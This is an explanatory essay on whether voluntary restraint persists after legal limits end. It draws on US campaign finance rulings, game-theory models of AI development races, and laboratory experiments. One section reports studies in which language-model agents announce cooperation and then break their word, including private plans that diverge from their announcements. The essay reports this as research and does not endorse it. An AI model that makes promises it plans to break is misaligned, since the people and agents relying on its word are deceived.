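# Whether voluntary restraint lasts after enforceable limits are removed

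## What changes when a limit loses its force

Laws and treaties often stop people from doing things that would benefit them, such as outspending an opponent, deploying more missiles or selling a product before it is safe. Such a prohibition can end when a court refuses to apply it, a legislature repeals it or it expires. Those it bound may then keep holding back voluntarily, or they may not. American campaign finance is a convenient first example because the US Supreme Court once removed a whole set of spending limits on a single day and left related limits in place.

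### Buckley v. Valeo

On January 30, 1976, the Supreme Court decided *Buckley v. Valeo*, a challenge to the Federal Election Campaign Act as amended in 1974. The Act capped what people could give to candidates and what candidates could spend. A House candidate could spend $70,000 on the primary and another $70,000 on the general election. A presidential candidate could spend $10 million seeking the nomination and $20 million after winning it. Individuals and groups acting on their own could spend no more than $1,000 a year for or against any one candidate. Anyone convicted of exceeding a cap faced a fine of up to $25,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

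The Court upheld the caps on contributions and struck down most of the caps on spending. Its opinion, which Justia reproduces in full, reasons that a ceiling on spending is also a ceiling on political speech, because nearly every way of reaching voters costs money. The justices compared it to being free to drive as far as you like on a single tank of gasoline. They found that a cap on contributions restricts speech much less, since the donor can still show support and speak independently, and that it guards against large gifts that buy favours. The Act's defenders argued that spending ceilings prevented corruption too, but the Court thought the contribution caps and disclosure rules already did that. It also refused to accept the ceilings as a way to equalise candidates or hold down the cost of campaigns, and held that the government may not decide whether political spending is wasteful.

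The Court left some spending caps in place, including those on party committees' general-election spending, which the challengers had not attacked as a restriction of speech. Presidential candidates who take public money must also accept a spending ceiling. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers the Act, explains in *Buckley v. Valeo* that the Court let this ceiling stand because candidates don't have to take the money.

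Kennedy's majority opinion in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010) extended the Court's protection of independent spending to corporations and unions, which until then could not use their general funds to advertise for or against candidates. The ruling freed a large part of what is now called outside spending, meaning campaign spending by groups other than the candidates and their parties. The spender must not coordinate with a candidate, according to the National Constitution Center's *Citizens United v. FEC*.

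### Restraint, limits, pledges and norms

A campaign shows restraint when it forgoes something that would benefit it, such as another week of useful television advertising that it could afford. The 1974 spending ceiling was an enforceable limit, meaning a cap or duty whose breach a court, regulator or other authority can punish. A candidate who announces after the ruling that she will stay under the old ceiling anyway has made a pledge, which is a public promise of restraint that no authority can enforce. Most of the safety promises of AI companies are pledges in this sense. If candidates in her state generally stay under the ceiling because each expects the others to do so and expects criticism for going over, they are following a norm.

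Candidates choose whether to accept the cap that comes with public money, but unlike a pledge, the cap is legally enforceable once they accept it. To receive matching funds for the primaries, a candidate had to certify in writing that the campaign would stay within the cap. Breaking it carried a fine of up to $25,000 and up to five years in prison, a longer maximum term than the one for breaking the mandatory caps.

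If two rival candidates both double their advertising, neither may gain much on the other, and both will have spent a good part of the year asking for money. They might both prefer to hold back together, but whichever of them holds back alone risks losing the seat. An enforceable spending limit addresses this collective action problem by punishing whoever exceeds it.

Campaign spending does not clearly fit this description. The Act's defenders pointed out that spending on federal campaigns had risen almost 300% between 1952 and 1972, while consumer prices rose 57.6%. Their opponents replied that it had grown more slowly than commercial advertising or the economy as a whole. The Court added that equal ceilings might handicap a candidate whom voters did not yet know. A well-known incumbent would be happy if both sides spent little, but her challenger might well not be. There is little reason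 to expect candidates who never wanted mutual restraint to continue it once the law no longer requires it.

### Four ways for a limit to end

Mitchell (2018), in *The Writ-of-Erasure Fallacy*, argues that courts have no power to veto or "strike down" a law. A court can decline to enforce a statute and can order officials not to enforce it, but the statute remains law until the legislature repeals it. A ruling of unconstitutionality is therefore a policy of non-enforcement, which lasts only as long as the courts stick to it. For example, in 1918 the Supreme Court blocked a federal ban on shipping goods made with child labour across state lines, but in 1941 it overruled itself and enforced a similar law on labour standards.

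The old statute can also come back into force. When the Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, nearly half the states still had abortion bans that predated the 1973 decision, many of them from the nineteenth century. Karsteter writes in the *University of Cincinnati Law Review* that officials could enforce them again within hours. In Wisconsin, people disputed whether the old law had revived by itself or needed re-enacting, and doctors did not know whether they were committing a felony. The state's supreme court ruled in 2025 that the 176-year-old law did not ban abortion.

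A dormant statute may do very little to restrain behaviour while it is unenforced. Mitchell's leading example is the Civil Rights Act of 1875, which outlawed racial discrimination in inns, theatres and railways. The Supreme Court refused in 1883 to apply it to private businesses. Congress never repealed those provisions, but later courts treated them as gone, even in cases of state-mandated segregation, where Congress plainly had the power to legislate. The provisions therefore constrained hardly anyone. A dormant law can only deter people who know it exists and think it might be enforced again. In any case, the *Buckley* ceilings do not seem to be dormant in this way, since the FEC cites them by their former section numbers and Congress amended the Act again in May 1976.

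Repeal removes a limit's text as well as its force. Anyone who wants the limit back has to get it through the legislature again, which is why Karsteter regards repeal as the only durable way to be rid of a dead law. Repeal also means that nobody can claim lawmakers still want the limit, whereas after *Buckley* a candidate could still say that Congress had thought $70,000 enough for a House primary.

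Some limits expire, including those in some arms control treaties. The duty ends on a date that everyone knew in advance, and nobody has to decide that the limit was unlawful or a bad idea. The parties still have a written standard that they know how to measure, but no obligation to meet it. They have also had years to negotiate a successor or prepare for a build-up.

Finally, a limit can remain in force while the authorities don't enforce it. When President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act of 1996, he directed the Justice Department not to enforce a provision restricting abortion-related speech on the internet, because he considered it unconstitutional. Mitchell points out that someone who breaks a law under such a policy risks prosecution under a later president. People who keep complying may only be avoiding that risk, so their compliance is weak evidence of voluntary restraint.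 Mitchell thinks the risk is much the same after a court has blocked a statute, though he grants that a defendant who relied on the ruling might have a due-process defence, or might escape because the time limit for prosecution had passed.

### Why an actor might still hold back

The simplest explanation for restraint that outlasts a limit is that the limit never constrained the actor. The 1974 elections took place before the new spending ceilings applied, so they suggest who would have hit them. According to figures the U.S. Supreme Court cited in *Buckley*, only 22 of 810 major-party House candidates spent more than $168,000, roughly the total the Act would have allowed them. In the Senate, 17 of 65 exceeded the equivalent amount, and both presidential candidates had done so in 1972. These counts are somewhat low because they combine allowances that the Act kept separate for primaries,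 general elections and fundraising. Even so, a typical House candidate who stayed below the old ceiling in 1976 was probably not giving anything up.

Some actors hold back because they believe in restraint. In 1974 two Senate candidates, Ramsey Clark and Charles Mathias, ran large campaigns while refusing any contribution above $100, though no law required it and the Act would have let an individual give ten times as much. It is hard to tell whether candidates do this out of belief or for publicity, since they can campaign on having refused large cheques.

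An actor may also hold back because it expects its rivals to reciprocate. For example, a candidate may limit her own advertising so that her opponent will limit his, but she needs a way to check whether he does.

Another penalty may also have replaced the legal one. A publicly funded presidential candidate who overspends faces an audit as well as prosecution. Less formal penalties can matter too, as when voters punish a broken promise, donors stop giving, or legislators threaten a new law. In *Buckley*, the Court expected "political repercussion", along with criminal penalties, to keep candidates within the contribution caps.

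Candidates who spend less than the old ceiling all look the same in the campaign accounts, but their reasons for restraint affect when it will end. If campaigns become more expensive, candidates who never needed to spend as much as the ceiling allowed will exceed it. If one side begins a huge advertising drive, an opponent who was only reciprocating no longer has a reason to hold back, while one who believes in the limit still does. Candidates who accept a cap in return for public money will keep to it only as long as the money is worth more to them than the freedom to spend.

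### Telling persistence from coincidence

To show that restraint has outlived a limit, one must first know whether the limit was binding. On the figures above, the ceilings would have caught about a quarter of major-party Senate candidates and under 3% of House candidates, so Senate and presidential races are the better places to look. *Buckley* is also limited as a test because the ruling came before any regular congressional election under the 1974 ceilings, so candidates had had no chance to get used to them. Candidates' later behavior can show whether they respected a standard that Congress had announced, but it is much weaker evidence of whether long habit survives the end of a rule.

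For restraint to be voluntary, the temptation to exceed the old limit must also have remained. On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down, by six votes to three, the federal caps on what party committees may spend in coordination with their candidates. For the 2026 elections, these caps ran from $65,300 to $130,600 in House races and up to $4 million in Senate races, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down coordinated campaign spending limits* (2026). That same day, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which had brought the case, sent its allies a memo advising campaigns to save their own money and let the committee pay for things such as polling and data modelling, as reported in Campaigns & Elections' *Supreme Court Strikes Down Campaign Finance Limits*. The temptation clearly remained on the Republican side. The Democrats are harder to judge because their party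 committees had over $125 million less. If they spend little beyond the old caps this autumn, it may be because they cannot afford more.

Lastly, one needs to compare actors freed from a limit with similar actors who were never under it. The 1974 ceilings applied to every federal candidate, so a comparison group for *Buckley* has to come from elsewhere, such as races for state office in states without a cap. Suppose that campaigns under a cap spend $100,000 each, while similar campaigns that never had one spend $150,000. A court then removes the cap. If the first group soon spends $150,000 as well, the law had been holding its spending down. If it stays near $100,000 while spending in the other group keeps rising, something else is holding it back. If spending is flat in both groups, perhaps because donors have lost interest, the low totals are not evidence of restraint.

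Actors who are still under a limit help to show how much difference the removal made. The 2026 ruling left the restrictions on coordinated spending by individuals and by political action committees in place, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits On Coordination Between Political Parties And Candidates* (2026), so these groups can serve as a comparison. The comparison also needs time, because a campaign organisation that has operated under a cap may take an election or two to find new donors and hire people to spend their money. Until then, it will look more restrained than it is.

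## When rivals have reason to hold back without enforcement

Suppose a law requires two rival firms to test each new product for six months before selling it, and a court then strikes the law down. Either firm can now skip the tests and reach the market first. Whether it does depends largely on how it expects the other to respond. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, gives fairly exact conditions under which both firms would keep testing out of self-interest.

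### One round and many rounds

The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma. Each round is a new product, and a firm either holds back by testing it or defects by skipping the tests. The table gives A's profit, then B's, in millions of dollars.

| | B holds back | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists label these payoffs T for the temptation to defect alone (5), R for the reward when both test (3), P for the punishment when both defect (1) and S for the "sucker's payoff" of testing alone (0). If B tests, A earns 5 by defecting and 3 by testing. If B defects, A earns 1 by defecting and nothing by testing. A therefore earns more by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both defect and earn 1 each, though each would have earned 3 if both had tested.

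A fine above 2 for skipping the tests makes testing each firm's best choice, whatever the other firm does. A firm that skips them alone then earns less than 3, and if both skip them, each makes a loss. This assumes the regulator catches every breach. If it catches only half, the fine must be above 4.

Without the fine, a firm has no reason to hold back in a single round. Over many rounds it may have one, because if it skips the tests today, the other firm may skip them tomorrow. Suppose each firm tests as long as both have always done so, and after any breach both stop testing for good. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. How well it works depends on the discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a firm values the next round relative to the present one. A firm with d = 0.9 values a dollar from the next product at 90 cents today.

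A firm that always tests earns 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − d) in total. A firm that defects earns 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Testing is at least as good if d is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Defecting earns the firm 2 more now and 2 less in every later round, so it is better only if the firm values each round less than half as much as the one before.

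The discount factor, d, must also include the chance that the firms will stop dealing with each other. If a firm values the next round's profits at 90% of today's but sees only a 60% chance that its rival will still be in business, its d is 0.54, which is barely enough to sustain restraint.

When both firms are very patient, with a high discount factor, d, restraint is possible, but whether it happens depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If each expects the other to defect in every round, each does best to defect too, whatever d is. The old law may have shaped those expectations, which is why some experimenters impose a sanction and then withdraw it.

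So far the firms have noticed every breach before the next round, but skipped tests may stay hidden for longer. If the other firm finds out only after k rounds, the defector earns 5 in each of those rounds, and restraint requires d^k to be at least 0.5. For k = 3, d must be at least about 0.79. A firm with d = 0.7 would hold back if its rival noticed breaches at once, but not if the rival took two rounds to notice, since 0.7² is 0.49.

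A larger prize also makes restraint harder. If T rises from 5 to 9, perhaps because the first firm to market now keeps most of the customers, d must be at least (9 − 3)/(9 − 1) = 0.75. A regulator would also need a larger fine, above 6, to deter firms.

A known last round removes the incentive to hold back. In that round a firm has no future restraint to lose, so both firms defect. In the round before, both know this will happen whatever they do, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real rivals seldom know exactly when their dealings will end, and a firm that is unsure can include that uncertainty in its d. But restraint is at risk if the firms believe that one product will decide the whole contest.

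### When the problem is only trust

Some rivals have no reason to cheat as long as the other holds back. Suppose customers are so wary of untested products that a firm that skips the tests alone earns 2 instead of 5, while the other payoffs stay the same. Each firm now does best to test if its rival tests, and to skip the tests if its rival skips them. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. If the firms trust each other to test, both will do so even if they face no fines and don't expect to compete for long.

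The more a firm loses by testing alone, the surer it must be that its rival will test too. With these payoffs, a firm should test if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to test. If testing alone meant losing 3 million rather than breaking even, the firm would have to think its rival was at least 80% likely to test.

A pledge is therefore more useful in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, where a firm whose rival believes its promise gains by breaking it. In a stag hunt, the firm gains by keeping its promise as long as the rival holds back too. Still, the promise doesn't prove much about the firm's intentions. A firm that has decided to defect also wants its rival to hold back, since it then earns 2 rather than 1.

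*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, treats races to build more capable systems as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. A company can be in both situations at once. It may prefer to adopt a safety test if its rivals do, yet rush out a new model even if they all delay theirs.

### How defection spreads

In a larger industry, some firms may tolerate a few defections before they defect themselves. In the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model, each firm has a threshold, the number of others that must defect before it does. If ten firms have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the firm with threshold 0 defects unprovoked. This triggers the firm with threshold 1, then those two trigger the firm with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have defected. If the firm with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the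 first firm would defect, because all the others would be waiting for at least two defections.

Because one firm is slightly more tolerant, nine firms hold back instead of none. A general collapse therefore doesn't show that most of the firms cared little about restraint. The nine firms could still stop holding back. If a newcomer that never tests enters the market, the number of defectors rises to two, and everyone else follows.

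This model suggests how a law can matter a great deal even if it directly constrains hardly anyone. Nine of the original ten firms would have tested without the law, provided the others did. By making the tenth firm test, the law prevented the chain of defections.

It also shows a drawback of the grim trigger. If ten firms all use it, each has a threshold of 1, so a single defection ends restraint everywhere, even if the defection was a mistake. Firms that tolerate one breach deter breaches less, but they can keep a single breach from spreading.

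### A race to one finish line

AI developers may face something like a known last round if the first very powerful system settles the competition. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

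A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards its rivals. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/n with n teams. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that figure is 1 or more, the team chooses full safety.

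If every team knows all the capabilities, the only capability difference that matters is the gap Δ between the top two teams. The runner-up can overtake a leader with safety s only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which makes its success worth about s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

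Averaged over all possible capabilities, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and so does a higher μ, because cutting corners then does less to make up for a lack of ability. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. A newer model also counts against having many developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) finds that splitting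 an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

In this model, the race is more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities than when they know nothing. This is compatible with the repeated game, where rivals need to detect breaches quickly, because the teams here learn how strong their rivals are, not whether they have cut corners, and they have no later round in which to respond. A company that publishes its safety tests gives its rivals a reason to reciprocate, but it may give them a reason to panic if it reveals that it is a month from a breakthrough.

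In the model, each team makes one choice, all teams have equal enmity towards one another, and they cannot make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that friendlier teams might agree to leave a dangerous equilibrium, but they do not model what would make teams keep such an agreement. Their paper is therefore more useful for explaining why restraint might fail without agreements than for judging whether promises could prevent that failure.

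### Promises with penalties

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) added such agreements to a model of a race between two developers that lasts about 100 rounds. In each round, a developer can work safely, which costs 1 and moves it forward one step, or unsafely, which costs nothing and moves it forward 1.5 steps. The developers share a benefit of 4 per round in proportion to their speed, and the winner gets a prize of 10,000, which they split if they tie. However, a developer that works unsafely may lose everything it has earned in a setback.

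With these numbers, Han and colleagues simulate 100 developers who meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. If the risk of a setback is below about 33%, unsafe work spreads, and developers do better when both work unsafely. Above about 78%, safe work pays better and spreads without outside help. Between those levels, both would be better off working safely, but unsafe work takes over.

They then let the developers promise each other to work safely. The promise takes effect only if both make it. A developer may

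- promise, keep its word and punish a partner who cheats;
- promise and keep its word, but never punish;
- promise and then work unsafely anyway;
- refuse to promise and work unsafely; or
- refuse to promise and work safely all the same.

Developers that intend to keep their word will work unsafely if their partner refuses to make the same promise. Theirs is a conditional pledge, which is a promise to hold back only if, or only as long as, named others do too. Anthropic's pause policies include somewhat similar clauses about competitors.

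Promises help most at the lower end of the middle range of risk, where developers that promise and punish cheats come to dominate. Developers tend to work safely without promising anything when risks are high, while most openly refuse to promise and work unsafely when risks are low. Han and colleagues count this low-risk result as an advantage over punishing all unsafe work, which can suppress risks they think are worth taking. But their measure of social welfare counts only the developers' earnings. If a failed AI system would also hurt the public, working unsafely could be a bad idea even when the developers' own risk is well below 33%.

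The punishment slows the cheat's development. If a punisher has to give up 0.3 of a step to slow a cheat by a full step, promises work well. If the punisher also has to give up a full step, some developers make promises and break them. Han and colleagues get similar results when an outside institution punishes cheats, although smaller penalties have less effect in the middle range.

Nobody has to make these commitments, but breaking one brings a penalty, as it does for a presidential candidate who accepts a spending cap along with public money. The model therefore gives little reason to think that unenforced promises would work as well. The version with punishment by rivals needs no authority, but one company must be able to slow another down. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the cheat's public reputation. The company might then lose customers or staff, but it's not clear that this would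 slow its research by anything like the amount in the model. Each race in the model also has only two developers, and each can easily find out that the other has cheated.

### When a shared danger favours restraint

A developer that expects a disaster to ruin it along with everyone else may hold back without any promise. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when profit-seeking AI firms would do this without government intervention. In their model, each of two firms advances its capability at a speed between 0 and 1, which it can change at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below 1. Once the more advanced firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does.

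Whether firms race or pace depends on the rate α at which a firm's own capability raises its profits, the smaller rate β at which its rival's capability lowers them, and the effective hazard. The effective hazard is the constant rate of disaster that would deter racing as much as the actual risk does. Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5, the firms race and cannot sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α = 1, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. Between 0.5 and 1, both are equilibria.

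The middle range resembles a stag hunt. Both firms would rather pace than race, but neither can bring this about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival never stops racing. The leader's payoff is 0.3396, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have received by racing from the start, and that small loss is enough to make it race. If the rival had stopped racing once it caught up, the leader would have done better by slowing down.

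Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that keeps pace with safety research gives up less growth. If g rises to 0.9, pacing becomes possible when the hazard reaches only 0.1, and constant racing stops being an equilibrium when the hazard exceeds 0.2. More patient firms also find pacing easier. If both firms prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing, a grim trigger can sustain pacing, much as it sustained product testing.

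AI companies can hide new capabilities for some time before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh also analyse what happens when a firm takes time to discover that its rival is racing. A firm that races secretly during this delay builds a lead that it keeps even if the rival then races too. Under the paper's formula, with the same values of α, β and g, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.75, the firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is at most about 0.27 of the time a racing firm needs to add one unit of capability. With a hazard of 0.9, the limit rises to about 0.61. With a hazard above the upper cutoff of 1, the firms can sustain pacing whatever the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting AI model evaluators such as METR see their unreleased systems.

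*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much gloomier result. In its model, a catastrophe does every developer the same harm no matter who causes it, so the harm cancels out when a developer compares deploying first with letting someone else deploy first. Developers therefore always deploy too early. Letting them verify one another's research slows the race for a while but makes its final stage unstable.

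The two models differ mainly in what a developer thinks it can achieve by waiting. If its rival waits too, both may avoid the catastrophe, but if the rival will deploy anyway, the developer that waits faces the same catastrophe without the prize. For both to hold back, they must also believe that the danger is serious. In their model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the hazard and the state of safety research, but real companies often disagree about these. A company that puts the hazard at 0.3 and a rival that puts it at 0.9 would fall in different ranges of the model.

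### People and AI agents in a laboratory race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which about 340 people played a simplified race in pairs. In each round, players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Two Safe players earned 1 each per round, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or both won 50 if they tied. A winner could then lose everything, and the chance of this rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

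A race lasted nine rounds on average. If a player must always play Safe or always play Unsafe, Unsafe is better at a maximum risk of 10%, whatever the rival does. At 60% or 90%, the race becomes a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other. Two Safe players earn an average of 59 each. At a maximum risk of 60%, a player who is Unsafe alone can expect 48.6, two Unsafe players 27.2 each, and a player who is Safe alone 5.4. Safe is then the better choice only if the rival is at least 68% likely to play Safe. At a maximum risk of 90%, a 3% chance is enough.

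Someone who reasoned this way would play Safe far more readily at 90% than at 60%. Fernández Domingos and Han had also predicted less Unsafe play at 90%, but they found no significant difference. The players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The odds were almost twice as high in the fullest version of that analysis. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks.

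Players' response to rivals fits the idea that people hold back as long as others do. The effect of falling behind is a problem for any agreement between unequal companies, because a company that has kept to the agreement may still defect once it starts to lose. Both findings need a new experiment to confirm them. Players with a few points at stake may also behave differently from executives whose company is at risk.

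Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same race with language models choosing the moves. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. It is hard to know how much these choices reflect strategy. When Pham and colleagues quizzed a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules 97% of the time but worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22% of the time.

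Language models are also poor substitutes for people in such games. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compares twelve models with earlier studies in which people cooperated in 20% to 50% of prisoner's dilemma choices. Every model fell outside that range, either cooperating far more or never cooperating. Experiments with AI agents are therefore weak evidence of how companies run by people would behave, though they are more relevant to a future in which companies let such agents negotiate for them.

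### Whether AI agents keep their promises

The agents in the race experiment could not make promises, but those in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) could. Groups of five agents played for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced what it would do and then chose its action. It could break its word, but the others could see whether it had and gave it a trust score for the next round. The study tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick in six games.

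In the Diner's Dilemma, which resembles the prisoner's dilemma, agents split a restaurant bill. Each gains by ordering the expensive meal, but all of them do better if everyone orders the cheaper one. GPT-5.2 broke its promises 96.7% of the time. In the Weakest Link, which resembles the stag hunt, each agent chooses how much effort to make, and everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort. GPT-5.2 broke its promises only 15.3% of the time in this game, and Claude Opus 4.6 never did in 1,000 decisions. These results are consistent with promises being more reliable when agents benefit from keeping them, although the games also differ in other ways.

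Where agents broke their word most often, their private plans already differed from their announced actions in over 90% of breaches. The instruction to maximise their own outcome may have encouraged them to plan these breaches, and a model's written plan may not accurately describe how it reached its decision.

Agents can break their word by cooperating as well as by defecting. Groups of Llama agents repeatedly announced that they would order the expensive meal, then ordered the cheap one. They broke their word 98.4% of the time but still earned an average of 2.99 per round, almost the 3 they would earn if everyone ordered the cheap one. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents broke their word about as often, but ordered the expensive meal and earned 2.

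Honesty did not guarantee restraint either. When Shi and colleagues put GPT-5.2 and Claude agents in the same group, nearly all of them began by promising to order the cheap meal and then ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were announcing the expensive meal and ordering it. They had stopped breaking promises and trusted each other more, but only because they no longer promised to hold back.

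A lone Llama agent did badly among other models because it tended to order the cheap meal when they promised to do the same, and they then ordered the expensive one. Among four GPT-5.2 agents, it earned 0.82 per round while they earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 while they earned 2.62. The gap lasted through all ten rounds, so it did not learn to protect itself even after the others repeatedly broke their promises.

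Other experiments help separate making a promise from keeping it. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) assigned models their announcements and had them play only once, so their only decision was whether to do what they had announced. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), agents could write freely to each other about rebuilding cooperation. In one exchange, a Gemini agent promised to cooperate in the next round, and both players did. In another, a Claude agent proposed that both cooperate, then defected while its partner cooperated. These selected examples don't show how often agents keep their promises, but they show why a partner needs to check what an agent does after promising.

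## What a withdrawn rule leaves behind

A law that rivals have obeyed for years has probably shaped what each expects of the other, and it may also have changed their habits and sense of duty. Economists and psychologists study such effects in the laboratory by imposing a sanction on people, withdrawing it, and comparing them with people who never faced one.

### Habit, expectations and obligation

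After a court strikes down the six-month testing law from the earlier example, each firm still has a testing laboratory, its staff and a launch calendar with six months set aside for testing. Both may go on testing because nobody has decided to stop. This habit doesn't depend on what the other firm does, but a new chief executive may end it after looking at the laboratory's cost.

The firms may also keep testing because each expects the other to. The old six-month rule then serves as a focal point, an option people converge on because each expects the others to choose it. Without it, the firms might agree that some testing is wise but disagree about how much. However, years of compliance under threat of a fine are poor evidence of goodwill, so each firm may suspect that its rival tested only to avoid the fine and will now stop.

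A rule can also weaken restraint. Suppose managers think it is wrong to sell an untested product, and a new law sets a small fine for doing so. Some managers may come to see the fine as the price of skipping the tests, and feel that a firm does nothing wrong by paying it. If that attitude outlasts the fine, firms will test less than if the law had never existed. Economists call this crowding out, because an outside incentive displaces a motive that people already had.

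If restraint falls after a rule ends, that suggests crowding out only if it falls below the level found among people who never had the rule. The end of any effective rule should cause some fall.

### A threshold that groups learned to reach

*Why feed the Leviathan?* (Guillen, Schwieren and Staffiero, 2006) reports the most encouraging experiment, in which 120 students in Barcelona played in fixed groups of five. In each round, every player received 10 points and chose how many to give to a common fund. If the fund reached 31 points, each player got 12 points. If it fell short, the players lost whatever they had given. Economists call this a step-level public good.

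If four players give 6 points and one gives 7, the four earn 16 each and the fifth earns 15. Nobody can gain by giving less, because the fund would miss the threshold. But if nobody gives, each keeps 10 points, and nobody can gain by giving alone. Cooperation can therefore last without a sanction, as in the stag hunt, if the players trust one another.

Six groups played 14 rounds without sanctions. Nine others played seven rounds in which anyone who gave less than 6 points lost 6 points, and everyone paid 3 points a round to fund the system. They then played seven rounds without it, as they had known they would. Another nine groups began with seven sanctioned rounds, but then voted on whether to keep the system. All nine voted to scrap it, some by only three votes to two.

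The penalty made it safe to try to cooperate. With it in place, a player ended the round with 1 point if the fund fell short, whether she had given 6 points or nothing. Without it, she ended such a round with 4 points if she had given 6, and 10 if she had given nothing. If her 6 points would decide whether the group succeeded, she should then have given them only if she thought the others were at least 50% likely to do their part.

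The groups that never had sanctions reached the threshold in 3 of their first 42 attempts and in none of the next 42. The sanctioned groups reached it more than 80% of the time while the penalty lasted. Groups whose penalty was removed automatically still succeeded 65% of the time afterward. Groups that had voted to remove it did worse. Their success rate is 48% in the paper's summary table, but the contributions listed in its appendix show 18 successes in 63 attempts, or 29%.

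In the last round, 8 of the 18 formerly sanctioned groups reached the threshold. Guillen and colleagues write that most of these groups cooperated until the end, which slightly overstates the result, though some of the groups that fell short came close. The groups with a history of sanctions still did far better than those without one.

Habit alone can't explain this. If all five players had kept giving the 6 points that avoided the penalty, the fund would have held 30 points, one too few, so someone had to keep giving more. Expectations seem to have mattered, because groups that had reached the threshold in every sanctioned round reached it 75% of the time afterwards, compared with 24% for groups that had missed it at least once. But groups with more generous or more attentive members would probably have done better in both halves anyway.

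Guillen and colleagues had expected the vote to help, since people who choose to govern themselves might feel more committed to it. It didn't, which they put down to earlier bad luck or poor coordination, because the voting groups had missed the threshold more often under the sanction. Once the sanction was gone, players who had voted to keep it gave about as much as those who had voted against it.

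### Games in which keeping your money always pays

Cooperation is harder to sustain when each player gains by giving less, whatever the others do. Mizuno and Shimizu (2023) tested this with 200 students at a Japanese university, who played a linear public goods game in groups of four. Each player received 20 points a round. The experimenters doubled the group's contributions and divided them equally, so a player got back only half a point for each point given. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each player would do best by giving nothing, but all four would double their points by giving everything.

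During the first five rounds, players in some groups lost 12 points whenever they gave less than 10. Giving 10 left a player only 5 points worse off after the return from the fund, so it was better than taking the penalty. The experimenters then removed the penalty without warning and ran five more rounds. Average contributions fell from 14.1 points to 7.7. In groups that never faced the penalty, they fell from 8.5 to 5.7.

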